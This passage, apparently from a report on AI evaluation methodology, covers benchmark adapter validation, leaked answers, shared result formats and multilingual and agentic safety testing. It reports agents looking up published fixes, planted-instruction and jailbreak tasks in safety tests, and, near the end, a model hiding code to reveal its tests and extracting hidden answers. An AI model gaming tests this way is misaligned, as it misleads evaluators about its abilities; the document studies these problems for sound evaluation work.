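A parity experiment answers that question more directly. The tester runs the original benchmark and the adapted version with the same agent, model, tools, prompt and settings. Shi and colleagues normally do this three times on each side and report the average with its standard error:

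$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $k$ is the number of runs. An adapter passes if the difference between the two averages is consistent with their standard errors. If it fails, the developers look for the fault and run the experiment again.

For example, suppose an agent scores 50%, 53% and 56% on an original benchmark and 48%, 51% and 51% on the adapted version. The averages are 53% and 50%, with standard errors of 1.7 and 1.0 points. The standard error of the difference is

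$$\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 2.0 \text{ points},$$

so the three-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance. With so few runs, an ordinary t-test would not find the difference significant unless it was between five and six points. An adapter could therefore lower scores by three points and still pass. Noisier runs make passing easier, because they increase the standard errors.

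Shi and colleagues report that they used parity experiments and code review to validate more than 80 adapters. The evidence for individual adapters varies, as these examples show:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference solutions that pass | Parity experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 99.2% | All tasks, through an earlier adapter |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 97% | 100 random tasks, plus 10 rerun after fixes |
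| HumanEvalFix (code repair) | 164 | 100% | All tasks |
| GSO (making code run faster) | 102 | 87.3% | All tasks |
| Omni-Math | 4,428 | At most 99.5% | 100 tasks |
| AIME | 60 | 100% | None, because the original has no agent test to compare with |

The reference solutions fail for different reasons. On SWE-bench Pro, 15 of them are invalid and nine tasks time out. On GSO, 13 do not reliably beat the required speed because running times vary. Eighteen Omni-Math problems have no reference answer.

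For some benchmarks, the team relied on two successive comparisons. For QuixBugs, a set of 80 small programs to repair, developers had already compared the original with a Terminal-Bench adapter, and the team then compared that adapter with Harbor's. If each comparison missed a three-point drop, Harbor's scores would be six points too low. The two comparisons also used different agents, Claude Code and Codex.

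The choice of model can also limit what a parity experiment detects. The experiment for CRUST-Bench, a test of translating programs from C to Rust, used GPT-5 nano, a small model. If the model fails a task in both versions, the scores match, but the adapter could still have a fault that stops a stronger model from passing. Testing at least one strong model would make such faults easier to find, though it would cost more.

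A successful parity experiment also does not mean that the benchmark is sound, because a faithful adapter copies the original's mistakes. For example, CRUST-Bench requires the translated program to match a fixed, handwritten interface, and Shi and colleagues found that its tests can reject a correct, memory-safe translation that uses a different interface.

### When an adapter causes the failure

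A minimal adapter can greatly lower a capable agent's score. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 on 350 software repairs. OpenClaw solved 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one, averaged over three runs. Liu and Han cite slightly different figures for this experiment.

With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or missing line break can make a patch unusable, and the scorer could not apply 69.1% of the patches the model submitted. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the evaluation software generated the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply.

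Patch errors account for most of the gap. Assuming the other 30.9% of the minimal adapter's patches applied correctly, about 62% of them solved the task ($19.3/30.9$). That rate is much closer to the full adapter's score, although the tasks with usable patches may have been easier than average.

Zheng and colleagues used the full adapter to compare seven scaffolds. For each scaffold, developers write only the code to create the agent, send it a task, save its session, delete it and set up its container. Shared software handles the prompt, the patch and the scoring. Scores for scaffolds running the same model still varied by up to 24.3 points, so a common adapter did not remove the differences in how they worked.

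Harbor's adapter for GAIA2 had a more basic fault. GAIA2 simulates events that occur while the agent is working, and its scorer waits for some of them. Shi and colleagues had human reviewers examine four GAIA2 tasks that leading models rarely passed. On all four, the adapter never sent the events, so every attempt timed out regardless of what the agent did.

Harbor normally puts each adapter through an automatic check, a human review and a final approval, but this fault went unnoticed until the team audited hard tasks. A low score had made the broken tasks look difficult. The audit covered more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken, though some of the faults came from the original benchmarks.

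An agent can also solve a task but fail to exit cleanly. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports 25 runs in which the agent fixed the software but then ended abnormally. The study did not count these as valid completions, which it measures separately from solved tasks. In three of Liu and Han's runs, DeepSeek's own scaffold similarly exited with an error after producing a correct fix. A platform that discards every run with an error would record these successes as failures. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by collecting the agent's changes even after a crash or timeout.

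### Processor, memory and time limits

Even a faithful adapter can give different results on different machines. Shi and colleagues ran the reference solutions for FeatureBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can add features to software, in two kinds of sandbox. All 200 passed in Docker, a common system for running containers. On Modal, a cloud service, 198 passed, so an agent could have lost a percentage point there without making a mistake. One failure came from a slow software download and the other from a crash in a scientific library.

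Hardware matters most when the benchmark measures speed. AlgoTune scores agents on how much faster they make a program, and its rules specify eight processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Harbor's adapter enforces the same limits and alternates between timing the original and improved programs, which reduces the effect of temporary slowdowns. Even ordinary software tests can need more resources than a sandbox provides. Shi and colleagues excluded one SWE-bench Verified task from a comparison with the official leaderboard because of hardware limits in their cloud sandbox.

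The set-up also includes the number of tasks running at once, because simultaneous tasks can compete for the same processor or network connection. Zheng and colleagues fixed this number at three for every scaffold and gave each task an hour. They also set a limit of 300 turns, but could apply it only to scaffolds that support turn limits.

On Harbor-Index, the set of 82 hard tasks, agents ran out of time without giving an answer in 453 of 1,476 attempts. The three highest-scoring models timed out in 18.7% of attempts, compared with 36.7% for the other six. Hosting may explain part of the difference, since the top three ran through their makers' own services and the other six ran through OpenRouter. A slow connection uses up the time limit even if the model is working well.

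The scaffold also affects how often an agent runs out of time. On matched Harbor-Index tasks, Terminus-2 timed out in 42% of attempts, while the other scaffolds timed out in 26%.

Longer time limits do not always help. Liu and Han reran Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode on their hardest software repairs with a ten-hour limit. None of the new attempts timed out, compared with 12 before, but successes rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89. Most of the attempts that had timed out were probably not close to a solution. Without this check, the earlier time limit could plausibly have explained OpenCode's low score.

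### Network access and leaked answers

SWE-bench uses real bugs from public software projects, so an agent with web access can look up the published fixes. In the early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the fix in 312 of 439 attempts, and in 152 of those the agent cited the number of the original bug report or fix. Claude models looked up the fix in 4 of 445 attempts.

Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved a fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The tasks in the two groups may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the fixes helped. But web access would probably have favoured the models that searched for fixes, which could change the ranking as well as raise scores.

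Liu and Han discarded these results. They had relied on the prompt to keep agents offline, but now blocked network access to everything except the model and a local source of software packages. This forced them to drop eight of the 500 tasks because their tests contacted a public website. It also broke OpenCode's search tools, which download a program the first time an agent uses them. The researchers installed that program in advance so that OpenCode would not have a handicap its users do not normally face.

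Blocking the network does not help if the answer is already in the sandbox. Zheng and colleagues found that containers for SWE-bench Multilingual included the projects' later history, with the official fixes. The software that built the containers had removed this history for Python projects but not for those in other languages. Agents could use numbers in the task description to find the right change.

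The researchers removed the later history and retested eight models on 300 tasks. None scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6 by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. The researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

The AgentCompass Team checked successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual for signs of shortcuts. Its software flagged 39.1% of GLM-5.2's successes, 17.0% of GPT-5.5's and 0.8% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. These figures may overstate the problem because the software flags any suspicious action, even without evidence that it led to the correct answer. GLM-5.2 also scored 15 points higher on SWE-bench Pro in AgentCompass than its official score. Shortcuts could explain some of that gain, but so could a different version of the scaffold.

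## Shared formats for results and logs

Testers can also keep their different harnesses and agree only on how to save the results. This takes less work than adopting a shared platform such as Harbor, because nobody has to rewrite a benchmark or an agent.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format and a public database of results. The paper describes the format as a translation layer above the harnesses. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, drawn from 31 reporting formats.

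### What a record contains

Each record is a file of structured text about one run of one model. It has four blocks of metadata.

The **source** block records the organisation behind the result and its relationship to the model's developer. It also shows whether the score was copied from a paper or leaderboard or came from the contributor's own run.

The **model** block identifies the model and either the company that hosted it or the local software that ran it.

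The **configuration** block holds settings such as temperature and reply length. For agents, it can also hold the tools, the sandbox and the limits on the run.

The **results** block records each score and how to interpret it, including whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a coding test.

A contributor can add a second file with one line per test item. Each line contains the prompt, the model's output, the reference answer and the score. For an agent, the line holds the whole exchange of messages and tool calls. A line can also include a hash, a code computed from the question and its reference answer, which lets a reader match questions that two testers numbered differently.

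The format has few compulsory fields, and one of them, the harness name, accepts "unknown". Batzner and colleagues kept the requirements loose because a stricter format would exclude many existing results. The database also keeps conflicting results, such as the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, and the harness field shows where they differ.

Converters translate logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Inspect puts its log in a single file, while HELM spreads the same kind of information over several. EleutherAI's harness saves individual answers only if the tester turns that option on. Contributors have written more converters for public leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. A validator then checks that each record has the required fields and the right data types, but it can't check that the score is correct.

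### How one missing field misleads

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and researchers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Lower is better. The formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N},$$

where $L$ is the model's total prediction loss on the text and $N$ is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words.

This shortened record uses a real score for Llama 2 7B that Batzner and colleagues report. The organisation is invented.

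```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "lm-evaluation-harness"},
  "model_info": {"id": "meta-llama/Llama-2-7b"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "WikiText",
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_name": "word_perplexity",
      "lower_is_better": true
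    },
    "score_details": {"score": 8.79}
  }]
}
```

A model with a word-level perplexity of 8.79 has a perplexity of 5.47 on the same text when the script counts tokens instead. The text therefore has about 1.28 tokens per word, since $\ln 8.79 / \ln 5.47 \approx 1.28$.

Suppose another team compresses the model, measures a perplexity of 6.00 per token, and leaves out `metric_name`. A reader who compares 6.00 with 8.79 will conclude that compression improved the model. The correct comparison is with 5.47, and it shows the model got slightly worse. The model family, the text and the direction of the score all match, so nothing else in the results block would reveal the mistake.

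The format makes the metric's identifier optional. Batzner and colleagues found that 77% of results included the identifier when they weighted the 31 source formats equally.

### The Evaluation Cards study

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) uses these records to measure what public reports leave out. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The results came from Every Eval Ever, which had collected them through its harness converters, leaderboard scrapes and direct contributions. The researchers added benchmark descriptions that a language model had compiled from papers and dataset pages, and model details from public catalogues. Their software then matched the different names that sources use for the same thing. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

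They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each included the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. These settings were the temperature and maximum reply length, plus the agent's plan and limits for agent tests.

| Missing information | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| At least one required setting | 96.5% |
| Maximum reply length | 95.6% |
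| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent's plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
| Agent's limits (agent tests only) | 100% |

In 180 cases, both the developer and an independent tester had reported on the same model and benchmark. The independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures do not show that testers kept the settings secret, because a scraper can copy a score from a leaderboard and miss settings published elsewhere. One record for GPT-4o, taken from a HELM leaderboard, lists the HELM version and the model's host as unknown, although HELM's own run files can identify the host. Reuel and colleagues reply that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That fairly describes what a leaderboard's readers see, but it does not establish how much a determined reader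 could find.

The median benchmark in the study had 10.7% of the 28 documentation fields that the researchers looked for, or about three. This low figure mostly reflects missing descriptions, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. Some of the benchmarks without a description may have good documentation that nobody has processed.

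Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, reported scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The threshold does not account for random variation, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that errors in matching benchmark names could create false disagreements.

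### Formats for trajectories

Trajectories also have shared formats. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes one that covers the full history of a run. The format is meant for debugging and model training as well as evaluation.

An ATIF file for the date-repair task might not show whether the repair passed. NVIDIA's *Struct AtifTrajectory* lists top-level fields for the agent, the steps and the run's overall metrics, but none specifically for the task's score. Harbor keeps the scorer's files in a separate folder, so a tester who shares only the trajectory may leave out the evidence for the score.

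According to Batzner and colleagues, Inspect's log keeps the task, model, software versions, generation settings, solver steps, scores and a trace of each sample together. This makes it more useful for checking a published result, but the log follows Inspect's own structure, so other tools need a converter to read it.

ATIF has spread beyond Harbor. A package for the Go programming language can read ATIF files. NVIDIA's agent toolkit also supports the format but, according to NVIDIA's *nat.atif*, relaxes some of its rules, so a file that the toolkit accepts might fail a stricter check elsewhere.

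In July, the agent software company Letta (2026) released a different trajectory format for agents that learn from past sessions. It cuts metadata to save tokens, whereas Letta argues that ATIF is meant for full replay and benchmarking. Both choices are sensible, but a log trimmed for an agent's memory may lack details that an evaluator needs.

### What a second team can rescore

With a good log, another team can rescore a test without paying to run it again. How they can rescore it depends on what the first team saved.

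| Change to the test | What the log must contain | What must run again |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "The answer is B" as well as "B" | Full replies and reference answers | Scorer |
| Correct a mistake in the answer key | Full replies | Scorer |
| Correct for the length of each answer | Log probability and text of every answer | Scorer |
| Use a different judge model | Full replies and the judge's instructions | Judge |
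| Apply better tests to a software repair | The agent's changes to the code | Tests |
| Change the prompt, temperature or scaffold | No log is enough | Whole test |

Rescoring also keeps the model's outputs fixed, so any change in the score comes from the marking. If the team reran the model instead, it would have to separate the effect of the new rule from random variation in the outputs. When a judge model does the marking, its verdicts can still vary.

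Reusing saved results can also cut costs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every benchmark has 1,000 short questions, and it leaves out the extra cost of agent tests.

Item-level records can also explain why a rerun gives a different score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question with HELM's official ones. They could match the questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

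The other three comparisons involved Entity-Matching, the task of deciding whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but they had no questions in common, because a newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order before HELM drew its sample. The mismatch was visible in the hashes, but anyone who matched the results by ID would have compared answers to different questions.

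On a reasoning test, HELM's official outputs for the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero. HELM's settings cut off each reply at the first line break, and the official replies all began with one. The new run, on different software, produced usable text. The researchers could see from the shared records that the official outputs were blank, but they had to check HELM's own files and code to find the cause.

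A third benchmark, WikiFact, produced matching scores only about 92% of the time for every model. Its temperature was 1, so some disagreement was inevitable. If a model has a probability $p$ of succeeding on an item, two independent runs agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For $p = 0.04$, this is about 92%. Random variation alone could therefore explain the result. The comparison was uneven, though, because HELM was set to request five replies per question but its official log contained only one.

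### Missing, private and selective data

A converter can't recover information that the harness never saved, and filling in a poor substitute can be worse than leaving the value missing. When EleutherAI's harness has logged no numerical score for an item, the Every Eval Ever converter records a score of 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect. If a model answers 72 of 90 scored questions correctly and another ten have no logged score, its accuracy on the scored questions is 80%, but averaging the converted file gives 72%. Recording 0.0 conflicts with the policy that Batzner and colleagues set for generation settings, which is to mark a value as missing instead of filling in a default.

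When an item's score is missing, the converters for HELM and Inspect compare the model's output with the reference answer. This may recover the correct score on a multiple-choice test, but on a test that accepts several wordings, it could replace the original scoring rule with a stricter one.

Some testers keep their questions private because publishing them would let developers train models on them, or because questions about dangerous subjects may be unsafe to release. The Every Eval Ever format accepts scores from private datasets, but its item-level file requires the input given to the model. A tester who must keep the questions secret can publish the overall score and settings, or give the full logs to a trusted reviewer, whose account other readers then have to rely on.

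Records can also be complete but selective. A developer could run a test five times and submit a full record of the best run without mentioning the other four. Neither the validator nor a completeness score would detect this. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present good documentation as proof of a good evaluation, so they assign no grades or pass marks. They concede that they can't fully prevent this misreading.

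The formats' designers defend accepting incomplete records. If Every Eval Ever had required the minimum settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for, only 1,763 of their 50,461 combinations would have qualified. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, expects reporting to improve as the format spreads. "Once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift," he says in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. The 2026 data can't confirm this because most of the results came from sources that weren't using the format.

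Some of the project's reviewers want tighter rules. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on the format. One reviewer proposes requiring a statement of whether a model ran through an API or locally, with a link to the weights if they are public. Another points out that the format has no way to mark a score as the average of a suite, so software can treat HELM's "Mean win rate" as a separate benchmark. A third asks how the format will handle systems that pass work between several models. The reply is that support will come when the format becomes more modular.

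Several result formats coexist. OpenEval collects item-level results in its own format and has its own converter for HELM. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* defines another format. Some projects have started to connect them. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a score to Hugging Face's Community Evals, where it appears on the model's page with a link to the full record.

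## How safety results depend on the test set-up

Safety tests are sensitive to the same set-up choices as other tests, but the right choice depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to know how a model usually behaves should copy the conditions in which people use it, while one who wants to know the most it can do should give it the best prompts and tools available. Some government tests have mixed these aims, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

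### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the US, UK and Singapore jointly tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), to which all three belonged, called the exercise a proof of concept. Its members knew that models had probably mastered some of the benchmarks, but this mattered little because they mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

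On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same examples. The three scores still differed by more than 5 points, with Singapore lowest at 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted answers differently and that they had set different limits on reply length. Once they had fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

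| Institute | GSM8K, after fixes (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, %) | SQuAD 2.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The margins in the table would not have revealed the problem with the first Singapore result. That result was 6.5 points below the US score, or 13 times the US margin, and a rerun with the same answer-extraction code and length limit would probably have been just as low. The US and UK scores on GSM8K may also still disagree slightly, since they are about two standard errors apart if the margins are standard errors.

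The network ran the model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, but did not publish separate scores for each, so the pilot can't show whether the choice of platform affects results. The causes the teams found were differences in configuration, so using one platform would not have prevented the gap unless the teams had also agreed on the settings.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer. The US team spent extra time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points above the UK team, though neither team had made a mistake. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the benchmark as a test of the model's "propensity" to make up answers. A carefully tuned prompt may hide some of that behaviour, but the score from the UK's basic prompt understates how well the model can read. The network's members concluded that the right amount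 of prompt work depends on the purpose of the test, and they found it useful to report a range of scores from different prompts.

Only the US team ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples in English for every question, which may have contributed to the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

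The network's second exercise looked at languages more closely. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards).

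Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot. A judge model marked each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew the language did the same. Where they disagreed, the human verdict counted. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks.

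The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu replies and 10.6% of Mandarin replies. These rates are about as large as the gaps between languages, so a team that relied on the judge alone could have drawn the wrong conclusions about which languages were safer, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The judge most often went wrong when a reply opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained the requirements for the sample and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

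Some of the jailbreak results may also reflect the set-up. The original benchmark gives the model its standing instructions separately from the attack, but the testers combined the two in one message. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less clear which instructions the model should obey. A product that keeps the two separate might resist the same attacks better.

The correct mark for a reply could depend on where the annotator lived. Canada's team judged the Cantonese replies under Canadian law, and the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems expired in Canada in 2016. A request to copy *The Waste Land* therefore no longer tested whether the model would help someone break the law.

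Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with the same settings in slightly different computing environments to measure how the environment affected the results. The exercise's list of methodological findings includes no estimate of this effect. The main results come from one run per language, after a few trial runs had given similar results.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, cites joint testing led by Singapore to support its claim that safeguards can weaken outside English. Vij and colleagues are more cautious and call their findings indicative.

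### Agents, fraud and hacking

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents. One part tested whether they would leak sensitive information or commit fraud. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two models on Moonshot with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The scaffold was deliberately simple, with few guardrails, and the tools only simulated actions such as sending money.

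Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, such as one to send private data to a stranger. In a third group, a harmless request left room for a harmful mistake, for instance when two contacts had the same name. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average across the languages.

These pass rates reflect both safety and skill. In the third group, an agent that could not work its tools failed the task even if it did nothing harmful, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution. Other agents did not recognise a planted instruction as an instruction and copied it as ordinary text. This could help them pass, because the rules counted it as resisting the instruction. A 23% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved dangerously in the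 other 77% of tasks.

France's team changed the judge's instructions to deal with part of this problem. It added a question about whether any tool call had failed, and it stopped asking the judge whether each task was malicious, since the testers already knew. Asking about malice had caused errors in the main test. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Overall, the two judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks.

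South Korea's team tested one of the agents at 11 temperature settings, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in pass rates. This may not hold for other models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the hacking part of the exercise, one model became less accurate as the temperature rose and another hardly changed.

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests using two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. But one of the models tended to end unsuccessful attempts early, and a more capable model might have used the extra tokens better.

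Faulty virtual machines were a bigger concern. Agents ran into bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but UK AISI warns that the bugs may have lowered success rates. In a test of hacking ability, bugs that lower success rates make a model look less dangerous than it is.

### Adding a scaffold to safety benchmarks

Developers usually run safety benchmarks by sending questions directly to the model, but many people now use models inside agents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026, revised October 2026) tested whether the scores hold when the model runs in a scaffold, using 60,112 scored answers from six models.

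It used four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. The fourth combines harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and checks whether the model refuses only the harmful ones.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. With ReAct, it reasoned in a loop and could use a few simple tools. With the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, which the first could then revise. With map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call and combined the results. The table shows each model's average safety score when answering directly, followed by the change in percentage points with each scaffold. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions.

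| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No data |
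| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

The averages for ReAct and the critic fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating a scaffold as equivalent to direct use. But the critic had larger effects on individual benchmarks, raising TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points and lowering accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer.

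Map-reduce did worst partly because it broke the multiple-choice format. When the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options, so the calls that handled those parts didn't receive them. Gringras tested a version that put the options back, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. Real users seldom list answer options in their requests, so this part of the loss might not occur in everyday use. Splitting up a real request could still remove other information that the model needs.

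### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

A smaller experiment compared answer formats by having five models answer 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. The table includes two comparison sets that do not test safety.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
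| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open-ended answers.

These differences may not be due to the format alone, because the scoring changed with it. Software read the chosen letter in multiple-choice answers, while a judge model assessed the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models behaved identically. Open-ended scores fell on MMLU, which is evidence that the judge was not equally lenient on every benchmark, and another model audited 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts. But the judge had different instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on some and strict on others. Gringras suggests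 that people rescore the answers without knowing the judge's verdicts, which would be a stronger check.

The study's findings also depended on the scoring method. An earlier version searched replies for keywords to decide whether a model had refused. Compared with the judge model, this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, keyword searching gave a fall of 14.2 points for DeepSeek, while the judge model gave a rise of 3.6.

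### Whether one overall safety score is reliable

Gringras also estimated how reliable it would be to combine the four benchmarks into one score. The measure, a generalizability coefficient, has the general form

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to consistent differences between models and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance due to everything that makes their order inconsistent. If $G$ is 0, the overall score is no guide to which model is safer. If it is 1, the score separates the models perfectly.

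The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so an overall score could be anything from useless to quite reliable. The uncertainty is probably due in part to the small number of models and benchmarks. The result is a good reason not to approve or block a model on an overall score alone, but it provides little evidence about how reliable each benchmark is on its own.

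In the same study, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%, partly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. The scaffold figure can also understate the effect on individual models, because effects in opposite directions, such as those for Opus and Llama 4, cancel out in the average.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. Without Opus, the average loss due to map-reduce falls but is still 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on that model. An independent team could check whether the software favoured Opus in subtler ways.

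Safety scores also depend on how unreadable answers are treated. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points if such answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 if they were left out. For Gemini in ReAct, leaving them out turned a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A similar choice can affect a capability estimate far more. METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

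The estimates differ because the model often cheated. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
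|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified, invented example shows why the rule has such a large effect. Suppose a model solves every task of up to 8 hours without cheating, then attempts four 30-hour tasks, cheats on three and fails the fourth. If cheating counts as failure, the model has solved none of the long tasks, and its time horizon is between 8 and 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model has solved three of the four, and its horizon is above 30 hours. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, only one long task remains, which is not enough for a useful estimate.

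Each rule can also distort the estimate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success may credit the model with skills it lacks, because finding a hidden answer is different from writing the software. Discarding such attempts removes evidence about the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only the 270-hour figure would think that OpenAI had made an enormous leap. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

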